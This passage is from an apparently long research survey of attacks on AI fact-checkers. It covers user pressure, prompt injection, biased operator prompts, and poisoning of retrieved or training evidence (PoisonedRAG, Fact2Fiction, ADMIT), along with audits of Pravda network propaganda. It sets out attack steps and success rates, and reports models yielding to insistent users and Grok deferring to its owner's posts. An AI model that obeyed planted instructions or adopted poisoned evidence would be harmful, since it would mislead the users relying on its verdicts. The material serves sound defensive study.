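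Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. On positions where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false assumption in all three attempts for only about 53% of the loaded questions. It also leaned towards agreement on the direct questions. It was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes, and 63.6% when it was no.

Plausibility seems to matter too. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) used cruder falsehoods, such as a politician giving a speech or a magic show at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected these in 84.1% of answers and accepted them in 10.0%. The two experiments differ in other ways, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, most successful misinformation is closer in plausibility to the party positions than to these cruder falsehoods.

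Much less is known about whether a user's stated politics can change a factual verdict. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of stating an identity from that of stating an opinion. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users describe their politics before they ask a question and press for an answer. Both studies measure a model's positions on political issues. A model might well change its tone or policy advice for a conservative user and still give the same verdict on an unemployment figure.

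### Insisting after an unwelcome verdict

Users can sometimes change a verdict by disputing it. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual but assertive objections persuaded models in 84.5% of cases. The models changed correct answers less often than wrong ones, but these objections still changed both.

Newer models are much firmer on simple facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. After the model had answered, a scripted user insisted three times on a different answer. The share of conversations in which the model ended up adopting it depended mainly on how hard the answer was to check:

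- For easily checked facts, it was 1.3%.
- For logic puzzles in which a single clue ruled out the user's answer, it was 6.4%.
- For puzzles that required combining at least four clues, it was 29.7%.

When models adopted the user's wrong answer on the hard puzzles, they usually couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Models gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they usually got wrong and 3.5% of the time on those they reliably got right. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models at maximum reasoning, neither gave in during nearly 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations.

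The style of argument made little difference. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of all conversations, slightly more often than logical fallacies or emotional appeals. In 84% of the conversations where pressure worked, it began to work after the first attempt, so persistence added little.

These results look far better than those of Seo and colleagues, but the tests differed. Seo and colleagues used open models, many of them small, included a large share of hard trivia, and presented the wrong opinion before the model had answered. Across the studies, users have the most influence when the model can't establish the answer for itself. A claim about last night's news may therefore be closer to the hard puzzles than to the simple facts, at least until a search finds good evidence. None of the tests of user pressure described here included a search.

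### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one sequence of tokens, whereas a conventional program keeps them separate. Markers show which parts came from the operator, the user or a search tool, and developers train the model to give these parts different levels of authority. But this learned behavior can fail. Prompt injection is possible because an order written in a web page looks much like the orders the model has learned to follow.

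In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might submit a claim with an instruction to call it true, perhaps to get a screenshot of the verdict. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the instruction in material that the system will process later, such as a retrieved page. An attacker can also put the instruction in a social media post, which the system processes when an innocent reader tags a chatbot to ask whether the post is accurate. The attacker can hide the instruction from people by putting it in the page's code or in text that matches the background.

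Simple instructions have been a fairly weak way to attack fact-checkers. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks that plant text among the documents a fact-checker searches. The tests used 100 claims from each of four collections, and the system retrieved ten passages for each claim. One attack planted a simple instruction to return a particular verdict. Another planted invented evidence written by a language model, without any instruction. An attack counted as successful only if it fully reversed the verdict. The table gives the averages over the four collections.

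| Fact-checker's model | Planted passages | Bare order | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 25.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 13.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7.8% | 45.5% |
| o1-mini | 1 | 18.0% | 27.3% |
| o1-mini | 5 | 13.5% | 40.5% |

The order worked better than invented evidence only against Llama with a single planted passage. Repeating the order made it less effective against all three models, perhaps because a repeated command is easier to recognise as out of place. Adding more invented evidence helped the attacker, since passages that agree look like corroboration. ADMIT's own attack, a refined form of false evidence, usually did even better.

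An order also gives the model no reason to reject the honest passages it has retrieved. A third attack in the same experiments gave it a reason by stating a falsehood and adding that documents that contradicted it were out of date. With one planted passage, this attack reversed 34.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts on average, compared with 13.8% for the bare order. Wu and colleagues classify the text as a malicious instruction, but it reads like a correction in a news story, so a filter that looks for commands could easily miss it.

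The bare order was simple, so these numbers don't measure what a more carefully designed injection could do. The models also date from 2024, and developers have since done more to make newer ones resist injected commands, though that work helps much less against false evidence.

### Attacks that contain no instruction

Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that security research has wrongly concentrated on injected commands rather than false content. Defences against indirect prompt injection try to detect text containing commands to the model, but even a perfect detector would miss a lie that contains none. A filter also cannot reliably recognise a lie by its style, because false statements can be written just like true ones, and language models are good at imitating a trustworthy tone.

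Schlichtkrull illustrates this with two invented advertisements for airline tickets. One contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore cheaper competitors, which a filter could catch. The other promises to refund most of the price after three days. Whether that one is an attack depends on whether the seller will pay the refund. The text can't establish that, so the system has to look for other evidence about the claim and the seller. Schlichtkrull concludes that AI agents need automated fact-checking as a security measure.

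To test this, he gave 19 models 60 invented cases, on subjects such as health, finance and charity, in which a search had returned a misleading document. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary. The share of misleading documents they included ranged from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for three other models. When he added a warning about the source and a sentence refuting the document, the range fell to between zero and 31.7%.

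The first set of figures shows how little a model can do with one document and no others to compare it with. The second probably overstates the protection, because Schlichtkrull always supplied correct refutations. Every case was also an attack, so a useless model that rejected every document would have scored perfectly.

When the system under attack is itself a fact-checker, it defends against a false page by finding other pages, and an attacker can plant those too. Schlichtkrull acknowledges this and notes that leading systems at the time verified only 60–65% of real claims correctly. His argument still shows that protecting a fact-checker from hidden commands leaves it with its main job of deciding which documents to believe.

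### Rules set by the operator

Operators steer a chatbot mainly by limiting its search and by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Every fact-checker needs such rules, but even well-meant ones can have side effects.

Liu and colleagues measured this with a rule that told their three Chinese models to judge the facts independently of the user's belief. With reasoning on, the rule raised Qwen's accuracy from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user was wrong. With reasoning off, it made Doubao commit to an answer less often. When the user was wrong, Doubao's wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 12.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%. When the user was right, its accuracy dropped by ten points. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, likewise found that telling models not to be sycophantic made some of them more sycophantic, although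 they tested debate questions, not facts.

Other operator rules reduce the number of corrections. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), models often correct a false belief when the user only wanted it noted down. The operator of a note-taking app has good reason to tell the model not to do this, but the same instruction could suppress corrections that users need.

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. While this source rule was in place, it could have affected every verdict on that subject, as the invented rule about public bodies did in the Norvale example.

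In a second case, soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The search Grok displayed was limited to Musk's account on X. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, and thought the behavior was probably unintended.

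xAI's explanation was similar. The company said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and published the new version. The known examples were requests for an opinion, so they don't show that Grok checked ordinary factual claims against Musk's posts. They do show that a model can favour its owner's views without any instruction to do so, which means that publishing the system prompt isn't enough to rule out this kind of bias. The searches came to light because Grok displayed them.

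### When the operator answers to a state

Governments can influence operators or run verification services themselves. Asmolov (2026) argues in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* that authoritarian states have already taken over the language of fact-checking and that AI will help them take it further. In Russia, the state-backed project War on Fakes endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. There is also a state-sponsored Global Fact-Checking Network, and the head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that it uses AI to identify false information.

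Asmolov connects this to "epistemic sovereignty", the authority to decide what counts as knowledge within a political community. Russia, China and other states want national AI models they control, and some European policymakers have similar ambitions for different reasons. If each country's fact-checkers run on its own model, he argues, they may return incompatible verdicts on the same event, and citizens will lose a shared set of facts.

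His article is a commentary and doesn't measure any verdicts. He warns that the TASS statement is evidence of intent, not of a working system. The evidence about the models comes largely from journalists' tests, in which DeepSeek avoided sensitive Chinese subjects and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT censored questions about the war. Refusing to answer is different from calling a true claim false, but it may serve a government almost as well because it leaves the official account unchallenged.

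Asmolov proposes using AI less as a judge and more as a guide to competing interpretations. He says this would make the tools harder for authoritarian governments to exploit, and he insists that it doesn't mean treating all claims as equally valid. This could help with disputes about why a war began. It seems less suited to a claim that a particular hospital was bombed on a particular day, because the government responsible might prefer a list of perspectives to a verdict. Whoever writes the system prompt would also still choose which perspectives to include.

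## Planting false evidence for the checker to find

Evidence poisoning means planting false or misleading documents where the fact-checker will retrieve them. An attacker can do this by publishing a web page, without controlling the user's question or the operator's rules. The attacker leaves the claim's wording unchanged and does not need to hide commands in the documents. The model judges the claim on the evidence it receives, as it should, but some of that evidence is fake.

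A planted document has to meet two conditions. The search must retrieve it, and it must then outweigh the honest documents that the search also returns. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, note that meeting only the first isn't enough. Researchers can construct gibberish that ranks at the top of a search, but it achieves nothing if the model ignores it. The chance that a planted document works is therefore a product:

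P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(verdict changes, given retrieval)

For example, a page that has a 10% chance of being retrieved and changes half of the verdicts when it is retrieved would work 5% of the time. Some tests don't measure the chance of retrieval. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact verification, gives the model honest and false documents in set proportions, so it measures only how well the model handles them.

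### Early evidence attacks

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning tested two ways to corrupt a fact-checker's evidence, adding documents written by a language model to the collection it searched and altering documents already there. Adding a document requires only somewhere to publish, but altering one requires the ability to edit a page the system already uses. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2023), Abdelnabi and Fritz classified attacks that plant evidence or manipulate existing evidence. They included changing a verdict to "not enough evidence" as a possible aim, since an attacker may only want to prevent a correction.

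*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) became the standard attack for comparison. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search returns. Each planted text begins with the target question, which makes it a close match for the search, and continues with a false passage that supports the attacker's answer. Qazi and colleagues report that five such texts per question gave the attacker success rates of 90–99% against GPT-4.

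Those tests had models answer questions rather than check claims. Wu and colleagues also point out that such attacks often assumed false text would make up most of what the model received. A fact-checker usually retrieves some genuine evidence too, and may search several times.

### A millionth of the collection

The share of a collection that an attacker controls is a poor guide to the danger. In their tests of ADMIT, Wu and colleagues planted up to five passages per claim. The collection for FEVER claims contains 5,416,568 Wikipedia passages, so five planted ones are about one in every 1.08 million. But the model receives only the top five search results, so one planted passage among them is a fifth of its evidence, and five are all of it.

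If a search returns k passages from a collection of N, and all the planted passages are among them, their share of the evidence is N/k times their share of the collection. Here that is 5,416,568 / 5, or about 1.08 million times.

A large collection therefore offers little protection by itself. HealthVer, a set of health claims, came with only 6,961 passages, so five planted passages made up about one in 1,400, nearly 800 times their share of the FEVER collection. Yet when the search returned five passages, the attack reversed an average of 82% of verdicts on HealthVer and 87% on FEVER.

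### Why sub-questions help, and how attackers get around them

He and colleagues tested whether agents that split up a claim are harder to fool. They attacked two such agents, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple system that searches for the claim without splitting it. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The claims came from AVeriTeC, where each claim has its own store of about 823 documents collected through Google. Each search returned the five documents nearest to the query. To each store, they added between about eight false texts (1% of the store) and 66 (8%), each up to 30 words long.

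In the Sean Connery example, a text in the style of PoisonedRAG says that close friends confirm he wrote to Steve Jobs to refuse the commercial. The text matches a search for the claim but doesn't answer InFact's sub-question about where the story first appeared. Searching for that still leads to the satirical site Scoopertino, and one accurate answer can be enough to refute the claim.

Fact2Fiction, the attack by He and colleagues, is designed to defeat this protection. A language model imitates the fact-checker by listing up to ten sub-questions. It then generates a false answer to each, keeping the answers consistent, and writes documents to support them. Each document starts with a query that the fact-checker might use to research the matching sub-question.

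The table shows the share of verdicts that each attack fully reversed.

| System | False texts added | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Simple | 8% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim helped against PoisonedRAG. With 8% false texts, the attack reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. Planted texts made up 88.1% of the documents retrieved in the simple system, compared with 63.2% in InFact. In DEFAME the share was still 83.9%, so splitting the claim probably helped there mainly because the planted texts didn't answer DEFAME's questions.

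Fact2Fiction removed most of this protection, succeeding almost as often on DEFAME as on the simple system. The attacker's sub-questions didn't have to match exactly, since DEFAME has no fixed list to copy. But the matching queries mattered. When He and colleagues replaced them with the claim itself at the start of each text, success on DEFAME with 8% false texts fell from 63.6% to 49.4%. On the simple system, which searches for the claim anyway, it fell only from 65.7% to 61.5%.

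In the main comparison, Fact2Fiction beat PoisonedRAG by 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points across the two agents and all amounts of false text. When there was little false text, its advantage depended on the model. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, Fact2Fiction with 1% false texts reversed only about 25% of verdicts, three or four points more than PoisonedRAG. With 8% false texts, it reversed about 46% and led by about 17 points.

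Small differences in these results deserve some caution. He and colleagues report two success rates for PoisonedRAG, 33.5% and 25.2%, in what appears to be the same test on DEFAME. Some reversals might also have happened without an attack, since a system can give a different verdict on a second run. Planting only the false claim itself, or a denial of a true one, reversed about 18% of DEFAME's verdicts, whether the false texts amounted to 1% or 8%. He and colleagues don't report a second run without planted texts, so it isn't clear how much of that 18% the texts caused.

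### What a published justification gives away

Before planting false evidence, a Fact2Fiction attacker submits the claim to the fact-checker and studies the justification for its verdict, which shows what evidence the verdict depends on.

One way to mislead a fact-checker is to tailor the planted evidence to counter its specific reason for a verdict. He et al. give the example of a false claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, which the fact-checker refutes because the bill doesn't restrict growing food for personal use. A generic false document would only say that the bill restricts gardening, while a tailored one would say that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit home gardening.

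The other is to decide where to put the documents. The attacking model scores each sub-question from 0 to 10 by its importance in the justification, then divides the documents in proportion:

documents for a sub-question = total documents × its score / sum of all scores

If three sub-questions scored 8, 4 and 4, an attacker with eight documents would write four for the first and two for each of the others. In the gardening case, the attacker would write more documents on what the bill says about gardening than on how the public reacted to it.

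This allocation produced the largest measured benefit from justifications. With 1% false texts, Fact2Fiction reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts using the scores and 33.6% spreading the documents evenly, a difference of 12.4 points. Without the scores, it did no better than PoisonedRAG, probably because spreading eight documents over as many as ten sub-questions leaves too few for the important ones. With 8% false texts, the scores added only three points. Tailoring the answers added 1.5 to 6.6 points on the two agents. No test removed both uses of the justification at once, so their combined value is unknown.

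He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Publishing verdicts without reasons could make the attack harder, but users would then have no way to check the verdicts. The protection would also be limited, because attackers can learn about the honest evidence elsewhere. Wu and colleagues got high success rates with ADMIT, which searches the web for that evidence and never uses the target system's justifications.

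Justifications can also expose an attack. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Florida is the only US state on both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic. According to a planted passage, mapmakers have found a waterway that gives Alabama an Atlantic coast. OpenAI's o1-mini changed its verdict to "refuted", but its justification stated that only Florida borders both and that nothing supported the story about Alabama. A user could have spotted the mistake by reading the justification, but would have been misled by the verdict alone. On present evidence, hiding justifications seems likely to do more harm than good.

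### False evidence written to survive honest evidence

ADMIT focuses on the second condition, outweighing honest evidence. The attacker first runs a web search and collects real snippets that contradict the desired verdict. A language model then writes a false passage, and a stand-in fact-checker judges the claim using that passage and three of the real snippets. If the verdict doesn't change, the writing model analyses the failure and tries another approach, for up to 50 attempts. The finished passage begins with search queries based on the claim.

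One example is the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The stand-in model rejected flat denials, stories about historical reforms and invented legal arguments. In the version that worked, Amsterdam was still the constitutional capital, but recent records described The Hague, where the government sits, as the de facto capital. The model could therefore accept the honest evidence and still return the wrong verdict.

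Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the passages and to act as the stand-in. Each passage cost 8 to 14 US cents on average. They tested the results on 11 models and four sets of claims: FEVER, HealthVer, the scientific claims in SciFact, and Climate-FEVER. The best-known result, an average success rate of 86%, comes from the setting most favourable to the attacker. The table shows averages over all the models and claim sets.

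| Planted passages | Search returns 5 passages | Search returns 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 68% | 69% |
| 4 | 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 86% | 75% |

The 86% figure applies when the attacker plants five passages and the search returns five, so all the evidence may be planted. When the search returns ten passages, at most half can be planted, and the average falls to 75%. In that setting, averages for individual models ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 87% for Qwen2.5-32B.

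Just one planted passage among ten reversed about half of the verdicts, so the models were clearly not counting passages for and against. Discussing a defence that has the model judge each passage separately, Wu and colleagues suggest that an honest passage often contains only part of what is needed to settle a claim, whereas the false one is written to settle it completely. Honest passages further down the results may also contain little about the claim, which could explain why returning ten passages instead of five didn't make a single planted one less effective.

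The averages probably overstate the effect on some models. Wu and colleagues chose claims that GPT-4o judged correctly with honest evidence, then used the same claims for the other ten models without checking whether those models also got them right. If a model already gave the wrong verdict the attacker wanted, that counted as a successful attack. GPT-4o's results avoid most of this problem. With ten passages returned, one planted passage reversed 38% of its verdicts, and five reversed 68%. Both rates are below the averages, even though the passages had been refined against GPT-4o.

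Success also depended on how firmly the model could judge the claim beforehand. In a separate test on FEVER claims, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with and without honest evidence before planting five passages among ten.

| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Correct both with and without evidence | 52% |
| "Supported" in one case, "refuted" in the other | 75% |
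| "Not enough evidence" in both cases | 98% |

In the last group, the model's original answer was that it didn't know, and the attack changed that to a definite verdict. As with insistent users, the model was easiest to sway when it couldn't judge the claim itself, so recent events are again a weak spot.

More capable reasoning didn't reliably prevent the attack. With five passages planted among ten, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was misled on an average of 71% of claims, and o1-mini, also a reasoning model, on 63%. But even the newest of the 11 models date from early 2025, and current ones may be better at detecting that a supposed official statement appears nowhere else. Some of the tested models already did this in individual cases. For example, one planted passage cited a leaked ministry report that sea levels around the Pacific nation of Tuvalu were stable. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it,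 while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the evidence that the sea was rising.

### Getting past the search tool

In ADMIT's tests, getting the planted passages retrieved was rarely a problem. Wu and colleagues tried BM25 and three search tools that compare embeddings. With five passages planted and five returned, the tools retrieved an average of 92% of the planted passages. The worst result was 45%, for a version of Contriever on HealthVer. Many HealthVer claims are fragments of search results with misspellings, so they may match a well-written passage less closely. Without the search queries at the start of the passages, the average fell to 77%.

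Retrieval alone doesn't explain why ADMIT beat other attacks. When the search returned ten passages, it found nearly all the planted texts from both ADMIT and PoisonedRAG, but ADMIT's success rate with five passages was 13.8 percentage points higher on average. Removing the real snippets and the stand-in fact-checker from ADMIT's writing process lowered its success rate against o1-mini on FEVER by about 32 points, although the search found the passages just as often.

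Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent that writes its own search queries. Planting five passages per claim reversed 88–94% of its verdicts, depending on the claim set. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that agents resist false documents written for the whole claim, but differences between the claims may explain it. Many FEVER claims state a single simple fact, so an agent's queries will probably stay close to the original wording. AVeriTeC's real-world claims give an agent more to investigate, such as who first published a story.

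### False evidence in the training data

Planted text can also affect a fact-checker during training. Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five false sentences for each training claim and added them to a classifier's training evidence. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC, a dataset with three labels, and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, which has six. They then tested the classifier on evidence with no planted sentences.

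The damage varied widely and was worst on LIAR-RAW, where the F1 score fell from 0.28 to 0.15. False sentences made up 35.2% of the training search results for that test. On RAWFC, the relative loss ranged from 1.1% to 15.2%. The exact losses are uncertain because each result comes from a single training run and the LIAR-RAW classifier was already weak before the attack.

In this attack, the attacker has to get false text into the training evidence before the classifier learns from it, but doesn't need to plant anything about the claims that users later submit. The attack matters mainly for operators who train their own classifiers on evidence from the web. A company that uses an existing chatbot with a search tool is more exposed to false pages that turn up when the chatbot searches.

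### How realistic are these attacks?

In the tests of Fact2Fiction and ADMIT, the researchers put false documents directly into the collection. A real attacker has to publish a page, get a search engine to index it and get it ranked among the few results the fact-checker uses. Wu and colleagues planted nothing on the live web, so their success rates are best understood as showing what could happen once an attacker has overcome most of these obstacles.

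The shortcut is especially important in the AVeriTeC tests, where the 823 documents for a typical claim are pages that Google had already found for searches about it. He and colleagues added their texts to that store, so the texts skipped Google's ranking and were ranked only by how closely they resembled a query. This gives a big advantage to a 30-word text that starts with the likely query. A web search engine also considers other signals, such as a site's reputation, so a new page may not rank well however closely it matches.

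Both groups cite Carlini and colleagues' *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024) as part of their case that their attacks are realistic. According to Qazi and colleagues, that work showed that an attacker could put malicious content into widely used datasets for less than $60, by buying expired web domains or editing Wikipedia just before someone copied it. This is good evidence of a risk to fact-checkers that search a stored copy of Wikipedia, but much weaker evidence that a new page can reach the top results of a live search.

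Agents add another obstacle for the attacker. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't know the user's question and the agent writes its own searches, so a single planted page may never come up. This is somewhat easier in fact-checking, because the attacker can choose a claim that is already spreading and guess roughly what people will ask. But Fact2Fiction also needs the system's first justification for a claim, so it can affect only later checks of that claim. The attacker has to publish the pages and get them indexed while people are still asking about the claim.

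An attacker may be able to avoid the ranking problem by adding to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run many searches and write long reports. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where users write the content. Some of these pages came up for many questions on the same topic, so one comment could influence many reports.

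Zhang and colleagues simulated this by changing the search results before the agents received them, without altering the real pages. The attack worked with as few as 13 words added to the text of one result. The altered result reached the agent in 57–76% of runs on a topic, and when it did, the report mentioned the attacker's product or business 38–51% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 22–39%. Retrieval was more realistic in this test than in those of Fact2Fiction and ADMIT, because the agents had to find the page through their own searches.

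However, the planted text promoted things such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin, and no honest page was likely to say that the restaurant didn't exist. If a false claim is about a well-known event, a fact-checker will usually find several reliable reports that contradict the planted text. For a claim about an obscure person or a local dispute, there may be few honest pages to compete with the attacker's page in the search results or to contradict it once the checker has found it.

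## What audits of public chatbots show about planted content

In most of the poisoning experiments, researchers put the false documents into the fact-checker's collection themselves. Audits of public chatbots instead show how much real propaganda appears in chatbots' answers. The auditors choose falsehoods that are already circulating, ask popular chatbots about them and judge the answers.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

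The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. It started two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By early 2025 it had at least 150 domains and published in at least 46 languages, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day.

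According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, an American company that tracks online falsehoods, concluded that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming. It could work through a model's training data or a chatbot's search results.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, on 15 of the 207 false claims it had traced to the network. NewsGuard's audits normally use three prompts for each claim, which makes 450 answers in total. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, and a "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign" prompt is designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. About 33%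 of the answers repeated the false claim.

Every question was about a falsehood that the Pravda network had spread, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary users get its stories in a third of their answers. The malign prompts also don't test fact-checking, because a person who asks for a propaganda article isn't asking whether a claim is true.

The result also depends on what counts as repetition. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre breaks down all 570 answers from an earlier NewsGuard audit, from June 2024. The chatbots stated the falsehood outright in 152 answers, repeated it with a disclaimer in 29, debunked it in 245 and refused to answer in 144. The share of answers that repeated a falsehood is 32% if those with disclaimers count and 27% if they don't.

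NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites and data on false claims, and it seeks AI companies as customers. It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. That makes independent tests more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss NewsGuard's results.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

In one such test, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less repetition of false claims than NewsGuard had. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also said that NewsGuard had grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

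They put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about broad Kremlin claims that major media had debunked, and five were about very specific claims from Pravda-linked sites, too obscure for anyone to have debunked them. Each chatbot received every prompt in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

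Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and just four of these used the link to support a falsehood. More answers may have drawn on Pravda, since a chatbot can use a page without citing it.

Of the other 30 answers, about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

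All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 14 (9% of answers to that set), and the five obscure ones produced 20 (13%). The three widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the search results.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would turn up across all kinds of questions. This test seems too strict, because false pages should have the most influence where accurate ones are scarce, so successful grooming could also produce links mainly on poorly covered subjects. They reply that Pravda doesn't seem to target such subjects, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day may cover many neglected subjects without targeting them. The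 study is good evidence that Pravda had little influence on answers about well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that seeding played no part in answers about other subjects.

The study is also small, as its authors acknowledge. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers in every session, so 416 answers to 13 prompts contain much less information than answers to 416 different prompts would.

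The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. McKenzie Sadeghi, a co-author of NewsGuard's March report, had already argued in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propagandists exploit gaps in reliable information. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, similarly describes hostile actors choosing subjects on which authoritative information is sparse. The two sides still disagree mainly about how large the threat is and what to do about it. Alyukov and colleagues favour more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and they warn that exaggerating the Kremlin's reach helps its propagandists justify their budgets.

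Later research supports the idea that coverage matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. The fact-checks may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other outlets may also have corrected.

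### From a web archive to an answer

Audits of chatbots that search the web reveal little about whether planted pages also influence chatbots through training. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, investigated this in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training data. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for the archive's software to find. Even so, 40,000 is tiny compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

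An archived page can affect an answer only if a developer uses that part of the archive, the page passes the developer's filters and the model learns something from it. What the model learned must then appear in its answer to a user's question. DFRLab looked for signs of learning in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the extra training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model reproduced the rest.

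| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not tested, because most of it is newer than the model's training data |
| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
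| Sites run by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but without the article text | No articles, but one press release almost word for word |

So the number of pages in the archive was a poor predictor of what the model had learned. The model may have learned the RT article because the archive contained so many copies of it. It couldn't have learned the Glassbridge articles from the archive, because the sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

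DFRLab's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that Pravda's growing presence will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A model that can recite an article won't necessarily call it true when asked, since the model may also have been trained on articles that debunk it. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to present a false claim as true.

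Still, influence through training would be harder to undo. An operator can immediately block a known site from its search tool, but removing what a model has learned may require expensive retraining.

### Foreign propaganda in 2026

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard jointly compared chatbots with search engines. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers turned each of 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran into one neutral and one leading question. They put these 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

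One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the false assumption. Overall, they debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their answers. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

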